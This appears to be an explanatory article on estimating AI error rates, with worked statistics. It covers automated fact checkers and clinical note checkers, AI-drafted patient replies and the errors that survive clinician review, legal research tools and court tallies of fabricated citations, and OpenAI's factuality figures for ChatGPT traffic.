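In the top row, the one-point change hardly matters. In the bottom row, it either reduces the estimate to zero or doubles the middle figure, depending on the direction of the change. If specificity were 93%, the estimate would be negative. To estimate a specificity of about 95% to within one point either way, people would have to label about 1,800 sound claims.

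Most teams label far fewer claims. Suppose people label 200 sound claims and 100 wrong ones to measure the checker, which then processes a practically unlimited number of new claims. If the checker flags 10% of the new claims, the 95% interval for the true error rate is about 2.8% to 10.5%. If it flags 6%, the interval is zero to about 5.3%. If people had instead labelled 300 random claims and found four errors, also a rate of 1.3%, the Wilson interval would be narrower, from 0.5% to 3.4%, and they would not need a checker.

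Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected checker gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. The checker helps most when about half of the outputs are wrong. Even a checker with 95% sensitivity and specificity is more precise, by their formula, only when the error rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many of the error rates that matter most in clinics, such as those for severe errors, are below that range.

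The correction also assumes that the checker performs equally well on the labelled claims and the new ones. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, and a checker may catch one product's errors more easily than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against measuring a checker once and applying the same correction to every model in a comparison, unless there is good reason to think the checker performs equally well on all of them.

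### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. The checker labels every output, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two in that sample corrects the overall rate:

$$r = f_{\text{all}} + (h_{\text{sample}} - f_{\text{sample}})$$

Here f is the share of claims that the checker flags, and h is the share that people find wrong. Suppose the checker flags 10% of 10,000 claims, and clinicians review a random sample of 400 from the full set. The checker flags 44 claims in the sample (11%), and the clinicians find 30 errors (7.5%). The checker's rate is 3.5 points too high in the sample, so we subtract 3.5 points from 10% to get an estimated error rate of 6.5% for the full set.

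The method helps only if the checker and the clinicians disagree less often than errors occur. If 20 of the 44 flags were false alarms and the checker missed six errors, there were 26 disagreements and 30 errors. The margin of error is then about 2.5 points either way, hardly better than the 2.6 points from the clinicians' sample alone. With only four false alarms, the margin would fall to 1.6 points. Achieving that without the checker would take about two and a half times as many human reviews.

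Lee and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference with the correction formula in simulated evaluations of language models. When the human-labelled set had a different error rate from the full set, prediction-powered inference gave biased results and the formula did not. Prediction-powered inference therefore better suits a clinic that can draw its human-labelled sample at random from the outputs it wants to measure. The formula suits a test set that researchers have deliberately filled with errors, as long as those errors resemble real ones. Both methods require people to check some outputs that the checker did not flag.

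### Statements in hospital summaries

Checkers do better when they can compare a statement with the relevant part of a patient's record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for the section of a discharge summary that covers the hospital stay. It splits the summary into statements, searches the patient's record for related facts, and checks whether those facts support each statement. Three clinicians labelled every statement in the summaries of 100 patients, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

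In the version published in a medical journal, the checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). HLTH reports that the checker outperformed the clinicians, but the checker was compared with their majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while the clinicians were compared with each other individually. If two clinicians each gave the right yes-or-no answer 94% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree on only about 89% of statements. The results suggest that the checker is about as good as a typical clinician.

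Overall agreement is also a poor guide to errors, because the record supported most statements in the AI-written summaries. In the preprint, when at least one clinician thought a statement was not supported, the clinicians' agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. Some fall is inevitable, since these statements exclude all those that the three clinicians unanimously considered supported. But if one clinician always disagreed with the other two, one of the three pairs of clinicians would agree, or 33%, so all three must rarely have judged the same statement unsupported.

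In one set of tests, giving the checker 50 facts from the record instead of five raised agreement on whole sentences from 73% to 93%. The cardiology checker received only five passages. A passage can hold several facts, but some of the checker's mistakes may still have come from missing context. The wording of the instruction also matters. When Fox and colleagues changed it, the share of suspected errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

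Checking is harder still without a source. Alansari and colleagues ran a contest to detect false answers in Arabic, allowing only fairly small models and no searching. Given one false and one correct answer, the best system would rate the false one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Missing facts

The hospital-summary checker cannot find omissions because it starts from the statements in the text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether other checkers could. They removed, added or altered one fact in each clinical note and kept the intact note for comparison. The main test had 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

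Eight simple checker designs gave the worse score to the note with added or altered content in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they gave the worse score to the flawed note in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Composo's own commercial checker scored 52% on omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that the model can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement in the note to compare.

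In practice, a checker is given one note, with no intact copy to compare it with. Among the four simple designs that score a note from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact ones. The correction formula can't produce a reliable estimate from these rates because its denominator would be 0.083 + 0.935 − 1, or 0.018. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would become an error of more than 50 points in the estimate.

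Two partial remedies replace the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades their severity, and then checks whether the note contains each one. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The second uses a single prompt, written by an automated optimiser, to have the model make such a list and check the note against it in one step.

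| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple design that scores from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single optimised prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about five cents per note, a tenth of the price of the separate checks when each consultation has one note. But it returns only a score, while the separate checks identify the missing fact. If 15% of notes had an omission, about 62% of the separate checks' flags would be correct, compared with 51% of the single prompt's.

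The single prompt also needs adjusting for each new set of notes. Its rule flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. On real notes from the three commercial scribes, the rule would have flagged 44% of the notes in which the earlier audit had found no error.

The near-chance results depend partly on the model and its settings. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning to keep costs low. With reasoning switched on, one design improved from 57% to 67% on pairs with omissions. A simpler version of the separate checks achieved 79% on the same pairs. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of intact notes, although it was also allowed some reasoning.

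Neither remedy works well when a fact removed from one place in the note still appears elsewhere. When Fox and colleagues removed an allergy or a finding from its main place but left a second mention, the separate checks caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. These cases would not count as omissions under a standard that accepts a fact anywhere in the note.

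## Errors that remain after human review: AI-drafted replies to patients

Several large US health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through an online portal. A doctor or nurse can edit the draft, send it unchanged, or write a new reply. The draft error rate measures how many errors the reviewer has to catch, and the residual error rate measures how often patients receive a wrong answer.

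### How draft errors become sent errors

Suppose 8 in 100 drafts contain a material error and reviewers miss two thirds of those. If staff base a reply on every draft, about 5 in 100 sent messages are wrong (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). Reviewers can also add errors of their own. If d is the draft error rate, m the share of errors that reviewers miss, and a the share of otherwise correct messages in which they introduce a material error, the residual rate is

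$$r = dm + a\,(1-dm)$$

| Draft error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | two thirds | none | 5.3% |
| 8% | two thirds | 1% | 6.3% |
| 4% | two thirds | none | 2.7% |
| 4% | 90% | none | 3.6% |
| 8% | 20% | none | 1.6% |
| 4% | 60% | none | 2.4% |

Halving the draft error rate from 8% to 4% halves the residual rate only if reviewers stay equally careful. If reviewers who missed two thirds of errors relax and miss 90%, the residual rate falls from 5.3% to 3.6% instead of 2.7%. It can't rise for these reviewers, because even with no review at all only 4% of messages would be wrong. But if more careful reviewers go from missing 20% of errors to missing 60% after the tool improves, the residual rate rises from 1.6% to 2.4%.

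Reviewers can reasonably check less when a tool improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who follows this rule and catches every error when checking would let no errors through if 5% of drafts contained one, but would let all of them through if 4% did. In a test with company accounts, an AI reviewer checked more when told the error rate was higher, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. This is only indirect evidence about doctors.

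### Harmful drafts in a cancer clinic simulation

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered simulated messages from cancer patients, then edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. The oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the problem wrong or failed to convey it.

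The 156 ratings covered 100 drafts, because two oncologists rated 56 of them. The 11 severe ratings could therefore concern anywhere from six to 11 drafts.

The article gives no harm rate for the edited replies, but the doctors seem to have kept most of what GPT-4 wrote. The replies they wrote without a draft averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, and the edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

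Agreement between doctors on the clinical content of their replies rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52 when they worked from GPT-4's drafts. This may be because they adopted GPT-4's assessment. If so, the same mistake could reach many patients.

Later studies have also often evaluated only the drafts, not the replies after human review. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from three systems on 51 messages, and clinicians estimated how much editing each draft would need.

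### Planting errors in drafts

Researchers who plant errors in drafts can count how many the reviewers miss. When Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted replies, primary-care doctors missed about two thirds to three quarters of the errors. The example above uses the low end of that range, two thirds.

An experiment with X-ray images found a similar reliance on AI. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

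The share of planted errors that reviewers miss depends on which errors the researchers choose. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find 100 errors planted in psychology papers. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. A hospital that planted only wrong doses could therefore get a much better result than one that deleted warnings. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

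The frequency of errors also matters. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose software is wrong once in 100 replies. Doctors in a simulation may also read less carefully because no patient is at risk, or more carefully because researchers are watching. Studies that plant errors can estimate m in the formula but not d, because they don't measure how often the software makes mistakes.

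### Comparing the draft with the sent reply

A hospital can automatically compare every draft with the reply that staff sent. This costs little and uses real messages, but it measures how much staff edit the drafts, which is a poor proxy for errors.

The first difficulty is that staff ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. Staff at a New York health system used 19.4%, and the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Errors in unused drafts never reach a patient. If clinicians tend to reject the worst drafts, the ones they use will have a lower error rate than drafts as a whole.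 The residual error rate should therefore be calculated only from replies that staff sent with the help of a draft.

Clinicians also change correct text. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits, which does not mean that the other 97.4% were wrong. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and estimated how much editing one clinician's reply would save another. A colleague's reply reduced the expected edits by only 24%, about the same as the 25–26% for the best AI models, so a competent colleague would appear as unreliable as the software if edits were counted as errors.

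Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, classified 142 edits that nine eye doctors in India made to draft answers about cataract surgery. Of these, 27 (19%) corrected wrong or ambiguous content. The other edits were 63 deletions (mostly to shorten the text), 43 additions and nine changes of wording or layout.

The number of changed words doesn't measure how important an edit is. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do use needles for some steps. The correction reversed the statement's meaning but changed fewer words than deleting a harmless closing paragraph would.

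An unedited draft may still contain a mistake that the doctor let through. When the doctors in Sharma's study could edit the text directly, they left 110 of 144 drafts unchanged, after an average of about 21 seconds each. One doctor left in advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Whether that counts as an error depends on the review standard, but leaving the advice unedited did not mean that he agreed with it.

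Editing can also introduce new mistakes. Nine of the directly edited answers contained informal phrasing or errors in grammar or punctuation. When the doctors instead told the software what to change, it sometimes deleted the wrong sentence. The doctors caught these deletions, but a busy doctor might miss one that removed a warning.

### Reviewing a random sample of sent replies

The most direct way to measure the residual error rate is to randomly sample sent replies and have new reviewers check them against the patient's message and medical record. The reviewers should not know which replies began as AI drafts. If they find a material error in 16 of 300 AI-assisted replies, the residual error rate is 5.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.3% to 8.5%.

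A hospital needs to check the saved AI drafts as well as the sent replies. Otherwise it can't tell whether a low error rate in the replies reflects good drafts or careful staff. Suppose 24 of 300 drafts contained an error, and 16 of those errors were still in the sent replies. Staff missed 67% of the errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 82% because there were only 24 faulty drafts. Measuring how well staff catch errors therefore takes a much larger sample than measuring how many wrong replies they send.

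New reviewers can miss errors too, especially if they see only the reply and not the patient's record, so the measured rate of remaining errors may be too low.

The closest example from live use involves a different tool, which gave clinicians in Kenya advice based on their own notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 clinics. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most of them minor safety concerns. The final record reflected this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Clinicians had therefore adopted at least some of it in 67 cases, which is 58% of the cases with potentially harmful advice (95% interval 49–67%) and 4.6% of all records. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

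These figures are close to those in the worked example, but the clinicians' task was different. They could avoid the harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas a doctor who sends a faulty draft unedited passes on the error. In 118 cases, the advice also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's first notes, a benefit that a count of adopted errors leaves out.

### Whether sign-off makes the draft rate unimportant

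According to Fox and colleagues, the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. UK regulators also consider clinician review when they decide whether some drafting tools are medical devices. The same argument applies to AI-drafted replies. Patients receive only what a clinician has approved, so errors in the drafts should matter no more than typos an author corrects before publication.

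There is good evidence that review helps. In a pilot trial in Kyoto, 17 physicians wrote hospital discharge documents for six simulated eye patients (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*). Specialists scored the overall quality of each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

| Document | AI draft, unedited | Written by a physician | AI draft edited by a physician |
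|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored highest for both types of document, although their lead over the physicians' own summaries was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The trial was small, a single specialist scored each case, and some of the team had helped develop the software. Sharma and colleagues also found an advantage for AI drafts. Other doctors, who did not know how the answers had been written, rated 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven based on directly edited drafts.

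The error rate of AI drafts matters unless reviewers catch every error. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that supervised drafting depends on the assumption that they do. If reviewers miss a fixed share of errors, doubling the draft error rate doubles the number of errors that reach patients.

That share varies widely between tasks. Human review cut significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. About 12% of the original rate remained, compared with 58% of the harmful advice in Kenya and at least two thirds of the errors that Biro's team planted. If 8% of drafts contained errors, these shares would leave about 1%, 4.7% and at least 5.3% of messages wrong, respectively. One likely reason is that doctors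 who dictate a note know what they meant to say, whereas a drafted reply can contain a judgement the doctor has not yet made, so the doctor may have no memory to check it against.

Clinicians also vary widely in how much they check before signing off. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 UK GPs who use AI scribes, in which 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of that gap may reflect differences in products or patients, but a signature doesn't show how much the GP checked.

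Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting, where a lawyer can look up a false citation but can find a missing precedent only by repeating the research. Replies to patients pose the same problem. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small AI models without special guidance did so in 2%. A doctor who reads a fluent draft about stomach pain may not notice that it lacks a question about vomiting blood. To catch such omissions reliably, the doctor would have to think through the reply before reading the draft, which would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

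## Legal research tools: wrong answers, wrong citations and refusals

The AI tools lawyers use for legal research can misstate the law, or state it correctly but cite a case that doesn't support it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024. Each tool made one of these errors in between 17% and 33% of its responses.

The tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database of legal documents and passes the results to a language model that writes the answer. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that this method reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". For comparison, the team also tested GPT-4 without a database.

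### The 202 questions

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can private parties bring claims under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the federal courts of the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
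| Factual recall | 30 | What year was a named case decided? |

The team copied 40 questions from a bar exam course and an existing AI benchmark, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the list before running the test, so they could not select questions that the tools had got wrong. They later reworded 15 questions, but leaving those out lowers the commercial tools' rates by only one or two percentage points.

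Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, to test vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the hallucination problem. They say their rates do not estimate how often the tools are wrong in everyday use.

### Wrong answers and wrong citations

The team checked by hand whether each response was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. Their grading guide illustrates the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

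| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

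A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the answer. For that reason, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's summary of its study, suggests that misgrounded answers may do more harm than invented cases. The study can't show how often the tools' citations fail to support their claims, because the published counts combine misgrounded and incorrect answers, and the team did not grade the citations in incorrect answers.

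Some of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the source. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Any lawyer should notice other errors, such as Westlaw's statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

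The team counted a response as incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one irrelevant to the question. It did not grade errors by severity, so the rates include trivial errors as well as material ones.

To test the grading, a fourth reviewer relabelled 48 responses without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 41 of the 48 (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for complex legal answers, but the sample is small, so the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 73% to 93%.

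### Refusals in the denominator

Suppose Tool A answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, while Tool B answers 90 and gets 15 wrong.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 15 |
| Refusals | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate over all questions | 12% | 15% |
| Error rate over answers given | 20% | 16.7% |

Tool A has the lower error rate over all questions, but Tool B has the lower rate over answers given. A lawyer reading an answer needs the rate over answers given, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. Refusals lower the rate over all questions, so a tool that refused every question would score 0%. A refusal still does less damage than a wrong answer, so a buyer should ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

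The same reversal occurs in the results from Magesh and colleagues. Their counts for each type of question add up to these totals:

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Error rate, all 202 questions | Error rate, complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 34 | 37 | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 34 | 128 | 16.8% | 45.9% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 66 | 51 | 32.7% | 43.7% |
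| GPT-4 | 98 | 87 | 17 | 43.1% | 47.0% |

Across all questions, Practical Law looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI and twice as reliable as Westlaw. When only complete answers are counted, it does about as badly as GPT-4 and slightly worse than Westlaw, though the two-point gap with Westlaw could easily be chance. Practical Law searches only a library of guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, so it often had nothing relevant to find. It gave no complete answers to the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another.

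The last column only approximates the error rate over answers given, because "incomplete" includes correct answers without citations. When a tool reported that it could find no relevant source, the team counted the response as correct if the question had a false premise and as a refusal otherwise.

Lexis+ AI did better than Westlaw on both measures. Part of the reason may be length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote 350 words, the expected share of complete answers with an error would be

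$$1-(1-0.206)^{350/219} \approx 31\%$$

Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between 20.6% and 43.7%. The tools also tended to fail for different reasons. The team identified reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant case, in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated responses and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. The most common cause of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI was a search that missed the best sources (47%).

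### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Practical Law from Thomson Reuters but not the company's Westlaw research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called this an unfair comparison with Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law was not meant for that kind of research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool's error rate over all questions was about twice that of Practical Law.

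After the update, Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, objected that the study included types of question the company "very rarely or never" sees. He said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on customers' real use, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He did not publish the questions.

Magesh and colleagues respond in the published article that only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. Their counts also allow a partial check of the objection. Without the false-premise and factual recall questions, which seem the least like ordinary research, Westlaw's error rate rises from 33% to 37% (56 of 150). On 20 requests to state a well-established legal rule, a very ordinary kind of question, Westlaw made errors in nine answers and Lexis+ AI in none. Unusual questions therefore don't explain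 Westlaw's high rate, although the remaining questions may be harder than the average customer's.

LexisNexis objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer told LawSites that they had defined the term more broadly than the company does, and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. LexisNexis (2024) promised only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues reply that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard even if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

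Dahn raised a better objection in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), arguing that the debate had ignored how much harm the errors do. The study did not grade errors by severity, so it doesn't show how harmful they were. He also preferred "errors" to "hallucinations", which many people take to mean only fabrications.

### Rates from 2024 and newer tests

The article came out in 2025, but all the answers date from March to May 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, and Magesh and colleagues say their results do not apply to it. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still reports, in the present tense, a rate of 17–33% for legal research systems that use retrieval.

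Rates have not necessarily fallen since then. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes fairly consistent improvement from one generation of models to the next, citing an earlier Stanford test in which Llama 2 hallucinated on 88% of legal questions, GPT-3.5 on 69% and GPT-4 on 58%. But Princeton researchers found in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that rates for free and low-cost models are probably not improving on legal tasks. The Princeton result is more relevant to people who use a free chatbot to represent themselves than to law firms that pay for a research product.

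The Princeton team also built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test whether AI agents can check citations by looking them up. The models are improving, but the team concludes that they are still not accurate enough for a task in which courts tolerate so few mistakes. Many court decisions are not freely available, so an agent that fails to find a case can't always determine whether it is invented or behind a paywall.

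### Why a tally of court cases is not a rate

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company.

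The tally grew from 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to more than 1,200 by April 2026 (Michigan Public, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). Between December and October, the database added about five cases a day on average.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. According to its description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

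A case enters the tally only if somebody notices the false material and a court then writes about it. An opposing lawyer may check every citation in a large commercial dispute, while a false citation in an undefended claim may go unnoticed. Growth in the tally can therefore come from more use of AI, more errors per filing or more careful checking. In this invented example, the error rate halves but the tally triples:

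| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that a court decision mentions | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the tally | 200 | 600 |

Researchers have begun to estimate how many court filings are prepared with AI, a number needed to calculate an error rate. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. In *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the Stanford team behind that estimate describes tracking AI use in four state courts with detectors calibrated on documented hallucination cases. Because the use of AI had come to light in those cases, the detectors may be worse at recognising AI-assisted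 filings that a lawyer carefully edited. Even an exact count of AI-assisted filings would not show how many false citations the courts had missed.

The tally probably also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to argue about whether a real case supports a claim. The tally therefore likely undercounts misgrounded citations, which Magesh and colleagues counted as hallucinations.

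Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. This doesn't prove that they make more errors per filing than lawyers do, because they may use AI more often or attract closer checking. Comparing tallies between countries is also unreliable. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so his total of 100 for the UK depends partly on how readily he suspects AI.

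The tally does show that courts around the world keep receiving invented authorities more than three years after *Mata*, from both lawyers and laypeople. It also documents how judges respond. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record.

To measure the share of all filings that contain an invented citation, a court could draw filings at random and look up every citation in them, whether or not anyone had complained. The court would not need to know which filings were prepared with AI. The Princeton team recommends that courts provide free access to all published decisions, which would make this check cheaper and let people without lawyers check their own citations before they file.

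## Chat assistants answering the public: real traffic and set questions

People ask general chat assistants such as ChatGPT about almost anything, so an assistant's error rate depends heavily on which questions a study includes. Developers can sample real user prompts, which gives an error rate for typical use. Outsiders can't see that traffic, so they write a fixed list of questions, often on topics where a wrong answer could do harm.

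In August 2025, OpenAI reported a major factual error in 4.8% of one new model's answers to prompts modelled on real use. Two months later, a group of public broadcasters reported significant problems in 45% of four assistants' answers to news questions. Much of that gap exists because the broadcasters counted missing links and missing context as well as false statements.

### False claims in ChatGPT's traffic

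OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, reports error rates for answers to prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". A grading model with web access identified the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. OpenAI calculated the share of claims with any error and the share of answers with at least one major error.

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results. GPT-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, reason at length before they answer, while GPT-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o, answer quickly. The last column is an estimate based on the other figures.

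| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

GPT-4o averaged about one false claim per answer, but only a fifth of its answers had a major error. Either most of its false claims were minor, or they tended to cluster in the same answers.

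Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is a lot for a study that reports error rates between 4.5% and 12.9%.

OpenAI reports these rates without the number of answers, a confidence interval or a definition of a "major" error. The rates are more than a year old, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

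### Why longer answers can reverse a ranking

GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of false claims than o3, but a slightly lower share of answers with a major error. Differences in answer length can produce this kind of reversal, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

Suppose Model A makes five claims per answer and 4% of them are false, while Model B makes 20 claims per answer and 2% are false. If errors are independent, about 18% of A's answers and 33% of B's contain a false claim. But B's answers also contain nearly 20 correct claims on average, compared with about five in A's.

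In OpenAI's test, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and GPT-4o about 7.8. For GPT-4o to have a major error in 20.6% of its answers, about 2.9% of its claims would need a major error, again assuming independence. If it had written answers as long as o3's, the expected share would be

$$1-(1-0.029)^{8.8} \approx 23\%$$

That is a little above the 22.0% for o3, so length alone could explain the reversal. But the rate for claims includes minor errors and the rate for answers doesn't, so o3 could also have made fewer errors, with more of them major. And with gaps this small and no confidence intervals, the reversal could be chance.

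A developer can lower the share of false claims by padding answers with obvious truths, or lower the share of answers with an error by shortening them, without making the model more reliable. OpenAI published both figures and the number of correct claims, which helps readers see whether a model improved by writing less. GPT-5-main wrote less than GPT-4o, but its share of false claims also fell, so shorter answers don't explain all of its improvement.

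### What a rate for typical use can hide

A sample of real traffic weights each topic by how often users ask about it, so it is well suited to measuring how often ChatGPT misleads its users overall. It is poorly suited to detecting errors on rare, high-stakes topics. If one conversation in 1,000 were about how to vote, and the share of those answers with a major error rose from 10% to 33%, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points, a change readers would probably miss.

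OpenAI gives one rate for all topics, so readers can't look up the rate for medicine, law or elections. They also can't rerun the test, because the conversations are private.

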